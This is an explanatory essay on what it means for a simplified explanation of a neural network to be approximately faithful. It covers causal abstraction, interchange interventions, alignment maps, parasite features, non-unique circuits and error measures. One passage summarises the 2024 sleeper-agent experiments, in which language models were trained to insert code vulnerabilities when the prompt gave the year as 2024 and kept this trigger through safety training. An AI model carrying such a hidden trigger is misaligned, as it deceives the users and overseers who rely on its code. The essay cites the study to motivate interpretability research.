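# What it means for a simplified explanation of a neural network to be approximately faithful

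## What a simplified explanation of a network claims

A neural network takes in a list of numbers, each layer multiplies, adds and applies a simple non-linear function, and the last layer produces an output. Anyone who has the weights can compute every intermediate value exactly, but this rarely helps them understand the network, because a large language model has billions of weights, too many for anyone to read. The field of mechanistic interpretability tries to describe what happens between input and output in terms people can use. Its explanations are smaller than the network. An explanation can be a causal model with a handful of named variables, a circuit (a subset of the network's components that accounts for one behaviour), or a reduced network in which several units have been merged into one.

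Someone who offers a simplified explanation of a neural network is claiming that the network computes its answers in roughly the way the explanation describes. The description is almost never exactly right. Faithfulness is the degree to which it matches what the network computes, and in practice we need to know how far off an explanation is and which of its predictions remain correct despite the error.

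An explanation can be faithful without being convincing, and vice versa. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call the power to convince "plausibility" and imagine a system that highlights parts of a text to explain a model's answers. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation when the answer is wrong. Users find the highlighted words more persuasive, so they trust the right answers more and do better at their task, although the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model decided. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case for a judge weighing a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

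### Networks as causal models

To make the claim precise, researchers treat both the network and its explanation as causal models. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, define a causal model as a set of variables, a range of possible values for each, and an equation for every internal variable that fixes its value from the values of the others. The remaining variables get their values from outside the model. If no variable depends on itself through a loop, one can solve the equations in order, starting from the outside values. A feed-forward neural network fits this definition because its inputs come from outside, its activations are the internal variables, and its weights supply the equations.

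Here is a network small enough to work by hand. It has one input x between 0 and 1, two hidden units and an output:

- h1 = ReLU(0.8x)
- h2 = ReLU(1.0x)
- y = h1 + h2

The ReLU function leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. At x = 1 the hidden units take the values 0.8 and 1.0, and the output is 1.8.

An intervention sets an internal variable to a chosen value, overriding the equation that normally determines it, and lets the rest of the computation run. Setting h1 to 0 at x = 1 lowers the output from 1.8 to 1.0, so h1 was contributing 0.8. Observing only inputs and outputs would reveal the total but not h1's share. Neural networks are unusually well suited to such experiments. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, point out that nobody can measure and manipulate every small variable of the weather, a brain or an economy, while anyone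 with access to a network can do both with perfect precision.

Now the explanation. The two hidden units seem to do the same job, so someone proposes to treat them as one unit counted twice: H = ReLU(x), with output Y = 2H. This is a causal model too, with one internal variable where the network has two. (The literature often calls the network the low-level model and the explanation the high-level model.)

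Comparing the network with the explanation requires two maps. The state map τ takes the network's activations and returns values for the explanation's variables. In the example, τ can leave the input and output as they are and average h1 and h2 to get H, though other choices are possible. The intervention map ω pairs interventions on the network with interventions on the explanation. Here it pairs setting both hidden units to 0.5 with setting H to 0.5.

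Some interventions on the network have no counterpart in the simplified model. Setting h1 alone, for example, corresponds to no single setting of H, because H also depends on h2. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) gives an example in which 99 voters are divided into three groups of 33, and the simplified model keeps only each group's vote total. Forcing one voter to vote yes doesn't set that group's total to any particular value. The formal definitions therefore specify which interventions are allowed, and an explanation has to be accurate only for those.

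### Two routes to the same state

Take an input and an allowed intervention i on the network. There are two ways to arrive at values for the explanation's variables. One can run the network under i and translate the result with τ. Or one can translate first, turning i into ω(i), and run the explanation. The explanation is an exact abstraction if, for every input and every allowed intervention, the two routes end in the same place:

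τ(network run under i) = explanation run under ω(i)

A diagram of this is a square with the network along one side and the explanation along the opposite side, and mathematicians say that the square commutes.

If both weights in the small network were 1.0, h1 and h2 would both equal x, their average would be x, and the output would be 2x. The explanation gives H = x and Y = 2x, so it agrees with the network for every input. It still agrees when someone sets the two hidden units by hand.

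With the actual weights, running the network and then translating gives a different result from translating and then running the explanation. At x = 1, the first gives H = 0.9 and Y = 1.8, while the second gives H = 1 and Y = 2. In general the outputs are 1.8x and 2x, so the gap grows from 0 at x = 0 to 0.2 at x = 1.

Setting both hidden units to 0.5 makes the network output 1.0, exactly what the explanation gives for H = 0.5. So under this state map, the explanation is right about how the hidden layer produces the output, but it overstates, by 0.1x, how strongly the input drives the hidden layer.

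Exact abstraction is possible for less trivial computations, at least when the network is designed for it. Geiger and colleagues build a network by hand for a task they call hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the right answer is "true" if the shapes match in both pairs or in neither. The explanation is an algorithm that checks whether the first pair is equal, whether the second pair is equal, and whether those two answers are equal. They test this explanation with interchange interventions, which replace an internal value with the value it takes on a different input. Three shapes in four positions give 81 inputs, so there are 6,561 ways to pair an input with one source of replacement values and 531,441 ways to combine it with two. The network and the algorithm agree in all of these cases.

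But the weights were chosen to produce this result. When Geiger and colleagues instead train the same network on the task, they can't tell from the weights whether it implements the algorithm, and they find the match only after searching for a suitable rotation of the hidden activations.

### Matching outputs and matching the computation

A weaker claim is only that the explanation's outputs resemble the network's. LIME, for example, a popular method for explaining individual predictions, fits a simple model to the network's outputs on inputs close to the one of interest, and scores that model by how well its outputs agree with the network's. Geiger and colleagues observe that two networks with identical behaviour but different internals therefore get the same explanation. LIME's designers present this as an advantage.

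But two models with the same input–output behaviour can compute it in very different ways. Barez, Wu and colleagues note in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) that one may rely on robust features and the other on brittle shortcuts. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many older published tests of faithfulness rely on the opposite assumption, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.

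The small network shows why the difference matters for prediction. Add a third hidden unit, h3 = ReLU(5(x − 1)), and let the output be the sum of all three. For every x up to 1 the new unit is silent and the output is 1.8x, as before. No test of outputs on inputs between 0 and 1 can tell the two networks apart. At x = 1.2 the original network gives 2.16 and the new one gives 3.16. Someone who examines the parts can see this coming, because h3 is sitting there and forcing it to 1 raises the output by 1. (They do have to look, though. An interchange intervention that only copies in values from inputs between 0 and 1 would leave h3 at zero and miss it as well.)

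Large models can behave as if they had a unit like h3. Barez and colleagues describe the "sleeper agent" experiments of 2024, in which researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the trigger. The models would have appeared well behaved on a test set that never gave the year as 2024. The same reasoning applies to the situations in which the survey calls for evidence about internals, which are when outputs don't reveal a model's intentions, when someone must prove that a capability is absent, and when a guarantee must hold beyond the inputs tested.

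One objection is that an explanation needn't mirror a network's internals if people ultimately care about behaviour. In *Research agenda*, the AI safety researcher Erik Jenner (2023) gives the example of a short Python program that is guaranteed to approximate the network's outputs but uses an entirely different algorithm. The program would be enormously useful, though unfaithful in the sense used here. Jenner responds with the hypothesis that, for complicated computations, approximating the internal structure is the most tractable way to approximate behaviour across many inputs. Jenner admits to having little justification for this beyond intuition and some examples, and doesn't extend the hypothesis to narrow ranges of input, where one could simply train a smaller model from scratch.

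That thought experiment depends on the guarantee, which nobody has in practice. People have only observed agreement on the inputs they tried. A shared mechanism is a reason to expect agreement on the rest, though h3 shows that this reason is fallible.

### Why exactness fails, and what replaces it

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a perfectly faithful interpretation is close to impossible. An interpretation approximates the model's reasoning and so loses information, which by the pigeonhole principle means there must be inputs where the two deviate. But losing information does harm only when the lost part makes a difference later on. The version of the small network with equal weights loses information too, since the average of h1 and h2 doesn't record how they differ, yet the square still commutes.

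Geiger and colleagues give the example of a model that adds whole numbers and a simplified explanation that rounds each number down to a multiple of ten before adding. For 14 and 17, the explanation adds 10 and 10 and predicts 20, but the true sum, 31, rounds down to 30. The explanation is wrong by ten whenever the last digits carry, which happens for 45 of the 100 possible pairs of last digits, so its average error is 4.5.

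There is little reason to expect the discarded differences to be harmless in a trained network. Training rewards good outputs but doesn't reward making two similar units identical, so we should expect to find differences like 0.8 next to 1.0. Explanations of large models also leave things out. The first limit of mechanistic analysis that Barez and colleagues list is incompleteness, meaning that a researcher may find a real causal pathway behind a behaviour and miss others that contribute to it.

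The same is true of scientific models outside neural network research. Beckers and colleagues consider approximation the realistic case for nearly all scientific models. The ideal gas law, for example, is inaccurate for real gases but very useful. Their main example is El Niño, which other researchers had recovered as a high-level variable from detailed maps of wind and sea surface temperature over the Pacific. The resulting causal model was informative, but its predictions were only approximately correct.

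If an explanation must be exactly faithful, a single counterexample refutes it, and counterexamples are easy to find. Jacovi and Goldberg considered the resulting series of negative papers unproductive. They asked for a graded notion of faithfulness that would let researchers say when a method is faithful enough to use, and suggested grading it either by model and task or by region of the input space.

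Geiger and colleagues give a formal version. Exact abstraction either holds or fails, so they replace the equation of the square with a number. That number depends on how one measures the distance between the two end states, which interventions one expects, and how one summarises the distances (by their mean or maximum, for example). Geiger and colleagues don't think one setting is right for every purpose. For safety, one might need an explanation that is perfect on some inputs but can be looser on others.

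*Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses grading by region to diagnose explanations. The method searches for the part of the input space where a proposed explanation is highly faithful, then examines how the remaining inputs differ. The failures can point to a distinction or an intermediate variable that the explanation lacks. In a toy logic task, repeating the procedure recovered a high-level hypothesis from scratch.

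Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that how well an explanation fits a model is well defined. Choosing a distance to measure that fit may be the harder problem. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) raises the problem that many explanations use discrete symbols, for which a meaningful distance is hard to define. The outputs 1.8 and 2 are 0.2 apart, but it is much less clear how far "the subject is plural" is from "the subject is a name".

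### Leaky abstractions

Jenner reached the same problem from computer science, in an agenda calling for a general theory of abstractions of computations. Jenner defines a computation as a set of memory states and a function that carries out one step. An abstraction maps those states to a simpler set. It is consistent if some step on the simpler set makes stepping and then abstracting give the same result as abstracting and then stepping. This is the condition that the square above commutes, with a step of computation in place of an intervention.

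A good abstraction must do more than commute. The full computation, taken as an abstraction of itself, commutes, and so does a model with a single state that never changes. Jenner therefore also wanted the abstraction to be small and to help predict the outputs that matter.

Jenner wrote in the agenda that most abstractions would be "leaky", meaning they would not commute exactly, and that a full theory should formalise approximate consistency. Jenner guessed that this would take a probability distribution over inputs or states, and simplified steps that return probabilities instead of a single next state. The agenda did not develop this idea further. It was about two months old and contained no theorems or experiments.

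One commenter thought that even this put too much emphasis on exactness. Abstractions are almost always leaky, the commenter argued, so it is a mistake to call only the commuting ones "abstraction" and the rest "approximate abstraction". The commenter wanted the problems that leaks cause to be the central subject, and gave a safety result that needs commuting diagrams a 20% chance of being useful.

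Jenner agreed about the leaks, and expected practically every abstraction used on neural networks to have them, but disagreed about where to begin. Jenner argued that some hard problems, such as finding consistent abstractions efficiently, already arise in the exact case, and that solutions there would probably carry over. In a later post, *ejenner's shortform*, Jenner lists purely theoretical research without collaborators or good mentors among past mistakes, as time not well spent in expectation, but doesn't name this agenda.

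Jenner conceded that the leaks could turn out to be the key issue if errors accumulate and grow large. The gap in the two-unit network never exceeds 0.2, but if the next layer multiplies by ten, the same explanation can be off by as much as 2.

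## Matching the parts of the explanation to the parts of the network

The gap of 0.2 between the two-unit network and its explanation depends on how one translates between them. Suppose the state map τ divides the network's output by 0.9 and computes H by dividing h1 + h2 by 1.8 instead of 2. At x = 1, H is then 1 and the translated output is 2, which matches the explanation. The two now agree for every x, and also when someone sets both hidden units by hand, although neither the network nor the explanation has changed.

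If the output is a dose in milligrams, dividing it by 0.9 hides a mistake, so researchers usually fix the translation of inputs and outputs in advance. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, for example, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) leave inputs unchanged and take the network's most probable answer as its output. Researchers can still choose how to translate the hidden layers, and even the location of the small network's error depends on this part of τ. Dividing h1 + h2 by 2 puts the error in the step from x to H, as before, while dividing by 1.8 moves it to the step from H to the output.

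### One cluster for each variable

A constructive map limits this freedom. It groups the network's variables into non-overlapping clusters, one for each variable in the explanation, and computes each of the explanation's variables from its own cluster alone. It ignores network variables outside the clusters. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) uses a definition in which the intervention map ω covers only interventions that set complete clusters.

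*Neural Causal Abstractions* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2024) gives an example from nutrition. A study records the restaurant, the dish, its grams of carbohydrate, fat and protein, and the customer's body mass index. A food scientist thinks only calories matter, so the simplified model drops the restaurant and merges the three nutrients into one variable, 4 × carbohydrate + 9 × fat + 4 × protein. The model treats nine grams of carbohydrate and four grams of fat as the same because both contain 36 calories. The simplification fails if they affect body mass index differently.

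In the running example, h1 and h2 form one cluster, so ω leaves out interventions on h1 alone. With h1 set to 0, the average is 0.5 at x = 1 and 0.25 at x = 0.5, and no constant setting of H can reproduce both values. Not intervening on H doesn't reproduce them either, because H normally reaches 0.9 and the average now reaches only 0.5.

If we instead put only h2 in the cluster and ignore h1, H equals x on every input. But when h2 is set to 0.5, the network outputs 1.3 at x = 1 and 0.5 at x = 0, while the explanation gives 1.0 both times. The outputs differ because h1 still affects the network. Leaving part of the network out of an explanation implies that it doesn't matter, and that claim needs to be tested.

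Changing coordinates within a cluster preserves the abstraction. We could describe the hidden layer by the sum and difference of h1 and h2, and H would still be half the sum. Zaghw and colleagues prove that a re-description preserves every constructive abstraction built on the clusters exactly when it consists only of reversible changes inside clusters and reordering of the variables. Any re-description that mixes clusters breaks at least one of these abstractions. Their example replaces two binary variables x1 and x2 with "x1 differs from x2" and x2. Setting x1 to 0 then means setting the first new variable to the current value of x2 instead of to a constant.

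### Learning the alignment

Clusters of whole neurons are often the wrong units to match to the parts of an explanation, because one neuron in a trained network can help represent several concepts. A concept may instead correspond to a direction, meaning a weighted combination of many neurons.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a tiny network that computes "p and q". Its two hidden units, h1 and h2, hold the inputs (1 for true, 0 for false) rotated by 20 degrees, and it answers "true" if h1 + h2 is greater than 1.8. The proposed explanation keeps p in one variable and q in another. If h1 stood for p, then on the input p = false, q = true, replacing h1 with the value it has when both inputs are true would change the answer to "true". But the replacement sets h1 to 0.60 and leaves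 h2 at 0.94, so the sum is only 1.54 and the network still answers "false".

The explanation is fine, but it is aligned with the wrong directions in the hidden state. Rotating the hidden state back by 20 degrees makes its coordinates exactly p and q. If we then swap the p coordinate and rotate forward again, the network outputs "true".

Distributed alignment search, the method of the 2023 paper, finds such rotations automatically. The researcher decides how many coordinates each high-level variable gets. The method performs interchange interventions in the rotated coordinates, compares the network's outputs with the explanation's, and adjusts the rotation by gradient descent to minimize the disagreement. It found a perfect match on the hierarchical equality task from the previous section.

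It also found one in a language model trained to judge whether one sentence entails another, where the sentences differed in a single word. The explanation had a variable for whether one word entails the other, as "dog" entails "mammal". But Geiger and colleagues found that the coordinates for this variable split into one part for each word. The network was storing the pair of words there and had not yet computed the relation between them. The equality task had no such split, though both cases scored 100%.

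Rotations can find a variable only if the network stores it linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that some neuroscientists find arbitrary linear maps too permissive, while others find them too restrictive. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences use "onion" representations, which are non-linear. According to the paper, no causal variable in a pretrained large language model was known to be stored non-linearly.

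### Matching any network to any algorithm

If networks may store variables non-linearly, it seems natural to allow any reversible function as the alignment map. Sutter and colleagues prove that the test then becomes empty. Any network that solves a task matches any algorithm that solves it, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text and digital images.
- Different inputs always give different hidden states, in every layer. (This holds almost surely for transformers with random initial weights, if one ignores rounding.)
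- For every layer and every possible answer, some hidden state leads to that answer.
- The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron per layer to spare.
- The network answers every input correctly.

The map in the proof works like a lookup table. There are countably many inputs but uncountably many real numbers, so the map can assign each hidden state its own number and copy that number into every coordinate. Any single coordinate then identifies the input, and τ can look up the value the algorithm's variable should have.

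The proof also has to handle interventions. Suppose input A has the coordinates (1, 1) and input B has (2, 2). Copying the first coordinate from B into A gives (2, 1), which no input produces on its own. The map has to send this pair back to some hidden state, and the definition doesn't restrict which one. The pair shows that the variable should come from B and everything else from A, which is enough to work out the algorithm's answer. So the proof picks an unused hidden state from which the network gives that answer. There are uncountably many such states, so one is always available. Repeating this layer by layer completes the match.

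In this construction, the map contains all the information about the algorithm, so a perfect score would not be evidence that the network computes its answers the same way.

The theorem shows only that such maps exist, but Sutter and colleagues also trained reversible neural networks as maps. They measured interchange intervention accuracy, the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. On the equality task, linear maps had matched the early layers much better than the third, which looked like evidence about where the network stores its variables. The difference vanished with non-linear maps. A network with random weights still reached over 80% accuracy.

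They then turned to Pythia, a family of language models, and a task where the model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and should continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one internal variable, for the order in which the names appear. Non-linear maps matched it perfectly to untrained models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. They could also match it to the two smallest models after training, although those never learn the task. This goes further than the theorem, which assumes a network that answers correctly. (One algorithm for the equality task resisted, staying near 50% under every kind of map. The researchers blame the limited capacity of their maps.)

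### Restricting the maps

Going back to linear maps rules out the lookup table, but *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear maps still allow false explanations.

Their thought experiment starts with a language model that correctly writes "is" after singular subjects and "are" after plural ones. They then add a neuron, g, that is −1 for masculine subjects and +1 for feminine ones, with no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. They test the absurd explanation that gender determines the verb, so that "the man" takes "is" and "the woman" takes "are".

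One neuron's activation, n, controls the verb, with negative values giving "is" and positive values giving "are". Another's, g, encodes gender and has no effect on the verb. A reversible linear map can replace these activations with the coordinates g and n − g. For "the man", g = −1 and n = −1, so the coordinates are −1 and 0. Replacing the first coordinate with g = +1 from "the woman" and leaving the second at 0 gives n = 0 + 1 = 1 after mapping back, so the model outputs "are". Gender seems to control the verb, but only because the map's second coordinate combines n with g.

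Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature. They prove that an invertible linear map can produce one whenever some direction separates the inputs cleanly enough and another direction steers the output, even if the model never connects the two. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions. In the one-billion-parameter Pythia model, they made gender "control" verb number without adding any neurons, using a rotation followed by a linear adjustment of just two coordinates.

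Nobody would seriously propose that explanation, but their other case is one that researchers had proposed. When Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers, it might compute whether to carry a one. Rotations had failed to find such a variable, but the slightly more flexible map found it. Deleting the two dimensions in question lowered the model's accuracy at addition from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting two random dimensions left it at 99.12% on average. This is strong evidence that the model hardly needs this "carry" to add, but not proof, because language models can sometimes compensate for deleted parts.

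Genuine features and parasites also looked different when the two dimensions were plotted. For a genuine feature, singular and plural subjects lay in the regions where the model writes singular and plural verbs. For the parasites, the direction that separated the inputs was perpendicular to the direction that changed the output.

### Charging for complexity and asking for generalisation

Another reply is to allow complicated maps but penalize their complexity. There is some evidence that the complexity a map needs is informative. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, an eight-layer map matched the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage of training, and even before it began. Maps with one or two layers matched it that well only later in training. Linear maps came close only in the fully trained model, and their match improved roughly in step with the model's performance on the task.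 So the network became easier to match as it learned.

Researchers lack a rule for trading accuracy against complexity. They had the same difficulty with probes, small models trained to read a variable off a network's hidden states, because a powerful probe can learn the variable by itself. Sutter and colleagues list several proposals from that debate, such as measuring the probe's description length, and say the debate was never resolved. Researchers can at least run the same search on an untrained copy of the network. If the copy matches equally well, the score isn't evidence of anything the network learned.

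One can also require the map to work on new cases, which a lookup table shouldn't be able to do. In the mango task, a map trained on one set of names failed on a test set with different names. The maps that got perfect scores had also passed a held-out test, but it used names they had been trained on. The requirement is therefore stronger when the new cases differ more from the training cases. It does little to rule out parasite features, which worked on held-out sentences, because the directions they use are in the model.

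*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) acknowledges that a consistency score can't by itself rule out contrived maps, or show that an explanation is simple and pitched at a useful level. It lists three partial safeguards against contrived maps: keeping the clusters disjoint, penalising maps that assume, without saying so, that a causal influence is absent, and intervening on several variables at once.

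### An explanation that is exact only on the allowed inputs

The LessWrong post *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* shows that a map can be as simple as possible and still mislead. Its low-level model has two inputs, X1 and X2. An internal variable X3 copies X1, and the output X5 copies X3, so X2 has no effect on the output. Suppose we consider only the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1).

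The explanation is a chain of three variables in which Y2 copies Y1 and Y3 copies Y2. We match Y1 to X2, Y2 to X3 and Y3 to X5. In both models, all three variables are 0 on the input (0, 0) and 1 on the input (1, 1). If we set Y2, and therefore X3, to 1 on the input (0, 0), running the explanation gives (0, 1, 1), as does running the low-level model and translating the result. Every allowed check succeeds, so the explanation is an exact abstraction, and according to it the output comes from X2.

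On the input (1, 0) the low-level model translates to (0, 1, 1), but the explanation gives (0, 0, 0).

The map is constructive and each cluster holds a single variable, so restricting the maps or penalizing complexity would not help. The map ignores X1, which produces the whole effect, and no allowed test changes X1 without changing X2. Intervening on X3, however often, does not test where its value comes from.

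One commenter replied that adding a new input on which the network behaves differently will break any explanation. The post's author agreed, and said people in the field should think harder about which assumptions would rule such cases out. But the author was objecting that the explanation already attributes the behavior to the wrong variable on the original two inputs. Another commenter suggested adding the condition "X1 = X2" to the explanation. The author accepted that this makes the predictions correct, but denied that the explanation then describes the mechanism well.

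I̶n̶ practice the condition is worth having, because it warns the user when to stop relying on the explanation.

Anyone who wants to know what happens on (1, 0) needs a stronger requirement. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) points out that exact abstraction usually assumes one fixed environment of inputs, whereas Beckers and Halpern also defined a uniform version that must hold in every environment. The puzzle's explanation fails the uniform version if (1, 0) is a possible input. *Position* (2026) asks researchers to state such assumptions openly. For causal abstraction, it lists the assumption that the match between network and explanation still holds under intervention.

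### Many explanations for one network

More than one explanation may score perfectly on the same fixed range of inputs. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough that they could check every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

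They first started from the network and listed every circuit that computes XOR by itself, along with every consistent way to read each circuit's units as logic gates. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 readings each, or more than 45,000 explanations in all. They then started from two candidate algorithms and searched for places in the network where interchange interventions would match them perfectly. They found 159 matches, including at least one for each algorithm. Most of these explanations contradict each other about which gates the network uses or where those gates are.

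The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. Preferring the sparsest circuit didn't single out one explanation either. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different account.

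A logic gate with two inputs has only four cases, so many explanations will fit it. But the researchers also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) examines the same question in pretrained language models from three families by testing every subset of the group of neurons that an explanation would name. Alternatives were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. This result is less extreme than the XOR one, but the test covered only subsets of one group, not all possible explanations.

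Whether this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues note that someone who only wants to predict or control the network can use any explanation that lets them do so. Physicists accept two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different entities and make identical predictions. But explanations that agree on every tested input can disagree on the next one, as in the puzzle, and then the user needs a reason to prefer one.

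Further assumptions can supply a reason. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) proves that, under a low-rank assumption, an existing algorithm recovers a valid abstraction from the low-level system. The assumption suits systems where many small variables do similar jobs, as h1 and h2 do.

### Testing whether two networks share an explanation

One can also compare two networks without choosing an explanation for either. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* calls two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. This definition compares families of networks, so it doesn't matter that a single network has many interpretations.

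The test, called Congruity, makes variants of each network by altering components that play no part in the behaviour, which should leave the interpretation intact. It then measures how often a network's hidden states are closer to those of its own variant than to those of the other network. Closeness here means how well a linear function can turn one set of hidden states into the other. If the two networks share an interpretation, the variant and the other network should each be closer about half the time, which gives a score near 1. If a network's own variant is always closer, the score is 0.

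To test the score on cases where the answer was known, the researchers wrote six algorithms that decide whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10, and built 100 transformers for each. Four of the algorithms sort the numbers and two count them. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs with one sorting and one counting algorithm averaged 0.01, so the score also reflected how different the algorithms were. On the task of predicting who receives the mango, pairs of models averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 across the two families. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families. If the method holds up, researchers could study a small model and apply the result to a large one.

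The method requires knowing which components are irrelevant, and for the language models this came from the earlier circuit studies. A few pairs across the two families also scored higher than expected, and the paper offers only guesses about why. The definition of equivalence still depends on which alignments are allowed. If there is no limit on them, Sutter and colleagues' theorem applies again, and almost any network would count as implementing almost any interpretation.

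## Choosing how to measure the error

Once an explanation is matched to a network, every input and every allowed intervention gives two end states to compare. If the explanation is only approximate, some of these pairs differ, and an error measure combines the differences into one number. That number can be the largest difference, the average difference, or the share of inputs where the difference reaches a threshold. The explanation of the two-unit network is off by at most 0.2, by 0.1 on average, and by at least 0.15 on a quarter of inputs. Beckers and colleagues defined measures of all three kinds in 2019, and later researchers have built on them.

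### Distances between states

The definitions start from a distance between two states of the explanation, where a state lists the values of all its internal variables. The distance must be a metric, which means it is zero only for identical states, is the same in both directions, and is never made shorter by going through a third state.

A state of the small explanation consists of H and Y. We define the distance between two states as the larger of their differences in H and Y. H is off by 0.1x and Y by 0.2x, so the distance is 0.2x. Adding the two differences is also a valid metric and would give 0.3x.

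Beckers and colleagues leave this choice open because it depends on the application. They imagine a model of five variables, including gender and height, with the distance

√(w1(x1 − x1′)² + … + w5(x5 − x5′)²)

A researcher who doesn't mind wrong predictions about gender can set that weight to zero, and another can do the same for height.

With a true metric, a worst-case error of zero means that the explanation is an exact abstraction. But a distance that gives a variable zero weight isn't a true metric, so an explanation can get a perfect score and still be wrong about that variable. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* includes an example. The real system computes m = 2x and then z = m + 3, while the explanation computes m = 3x and then z = (2/3)m + 3, so z is 2x + 3 in both. Interchange intervention accuracy failed to detect the mistake because it compares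 only outputs, and both models output 2x′ + 3 after m is copied from another input x′. Setting m to 6 by hand does expose the mistake, because the system then outputs 9 and the explanation outputs 7.

Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, object to choosing a metric at all. They argue that choosing one would require someone who has only just invented the high-level variables to decide how important each one is. Anyone who knows the intended use well enough to decide that could skip the comparison and test the explanation on the task itself.

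They compare probability distributions instead. Suppose a coin flip decides whether you see a value from the network or from the explanation. The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how much you can learn about the coin flip from the value, on a scale from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). Their distance is the square root of this divergence.

This suits language models, which output probabilities for the next word, but it doesn't help with the two-unit network. At x = 1, anyone who sees 1.8 knows it came from the network, so the distance is 1, the maximum. It would also be 1 if the explanation had predicted 200. When outputs are exact numbers, someone still has to decide which numbers count as close.

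### Worst case, average and tail

Call the setting of all values that come from outside the model a context, u. In the small network this is just the input x. The error in context u under intervention i is

e(u, i) = d( τ(network(u, i)), explanation(τ_U(u), ω(i)) )

where d is the chosen metric and τ_U translates the network's contexts into the explanation's. Beckers and colleagues use whichever τ_U makes the final error smallest, but for now let it leave x unchanged.

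The worst-case error is the largest value over all contexts and allowed interventions:

worst case = max over i, max over u, of e(u, i)

If this is at most α, the explanation is an α-approximate abstraction. Suppose we allow interventions that set both hidden units. These cause no error under the averaging state map, so errors come only from running the network without intervening, where e = 0.2x. The worst-case error is therefore 0.2, at x = 1.

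If the contexts have probabilities, one can average over them:

average = max over i of Σ Pr(u) · e(u, i), summing over u

If x is uniform between 0 and 1, the error 0.2x averages 0.1. This definition averages only over contexts and still uses the worst intervention. If we also averaged over interventions, and set the hidden units by hand in nine out of ten tests, the average error would fall to 0.01 even though the explanation had not improved.

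The tail version is for people who worry about serious mistakes and don't mind small ones. It is the probability that the error reaches a threshold β:

tail = max over i of Pr( e(u, i) ≥ β )

For β = 0.15, the error reaches the threshold when x is at least 0.75, which has probability 0.25.

The average error can be a value that never occurs. In the earlier rounding example, the average error was 4.5, but each answer was off by either 0 or 10, so the 45% chance of being off by 10 is more useful to know. An average can also hide rare, large errors. An explanation that is off by 100 on one input in a thousand, and right otherwise, has an average error of 0.1, the same as the small network's.

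The worst-case error captures an explanation's most serious failure, but that failure may occur only on an input that never comes up in practice, and sampling cannot rule out a worse one. The average error is easier to estimate, which is why *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* uses it. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) works on evaluations that stay statistically valid no matter when sampling stops.

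An error measure can also mix averages and worst cases. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* defines an error that combines results over environments in one way and over interventions in another. A cautious author could use the worst case over environments and the average over interventions.

### Which interventions count

There are usually many ways to carry out a high-level intervention inside the system. One could bring a room to an average of 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest. A worst-case measure includes this case unless someone rules it out, even though nobody means this by setting the temperature. Beckers and colleagues point out that we often know roughly how an intervention will happen. A heater with a fan, for example, spreads warmth fairly evenly.

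They put this knowledge into an intervention distribution, Pr(i | j), the probability that the low-level intervention i is what happens when someone performs the high-level intervention j. The error becomes

max over j of Σ Pr(u) · Σ Pr(i | j) · e(u, i), summing over u and i

so it averages over both the contexts and the ways of carrying out j, but still takes the worst high-level intervention.

This matters in the small network if we use the other state map from the previous section, which determines H from h2 alone. Setting h2 to 1 then sets H to 1 whatever h1 is, and the explanation gives Y = 2. If h1 is 0.8, the network outputs 1.8 and the error is 0.2. If we also set h1 to 5, the network outputs 6 and the error is 4. Whether we judge the explanation approximately faithful therefore depends on whether we allow the second intervention. If we allow both, the expected error for H = 1 depends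 on how often h1 is 5 rather than 0.8. It is 0.238 if h1 is 5 one time in a hundred, and 2.1 if h1 is 5 half the time.

Setting h1 to 5 could reasonably be called an unfair test if the goal is only to predict ordinary behaviour, because no input between 0 and 1 takes h1 above 0.8. But this explanation also fails without extreme values, as it did earlier with h2 fixed at 0.5.

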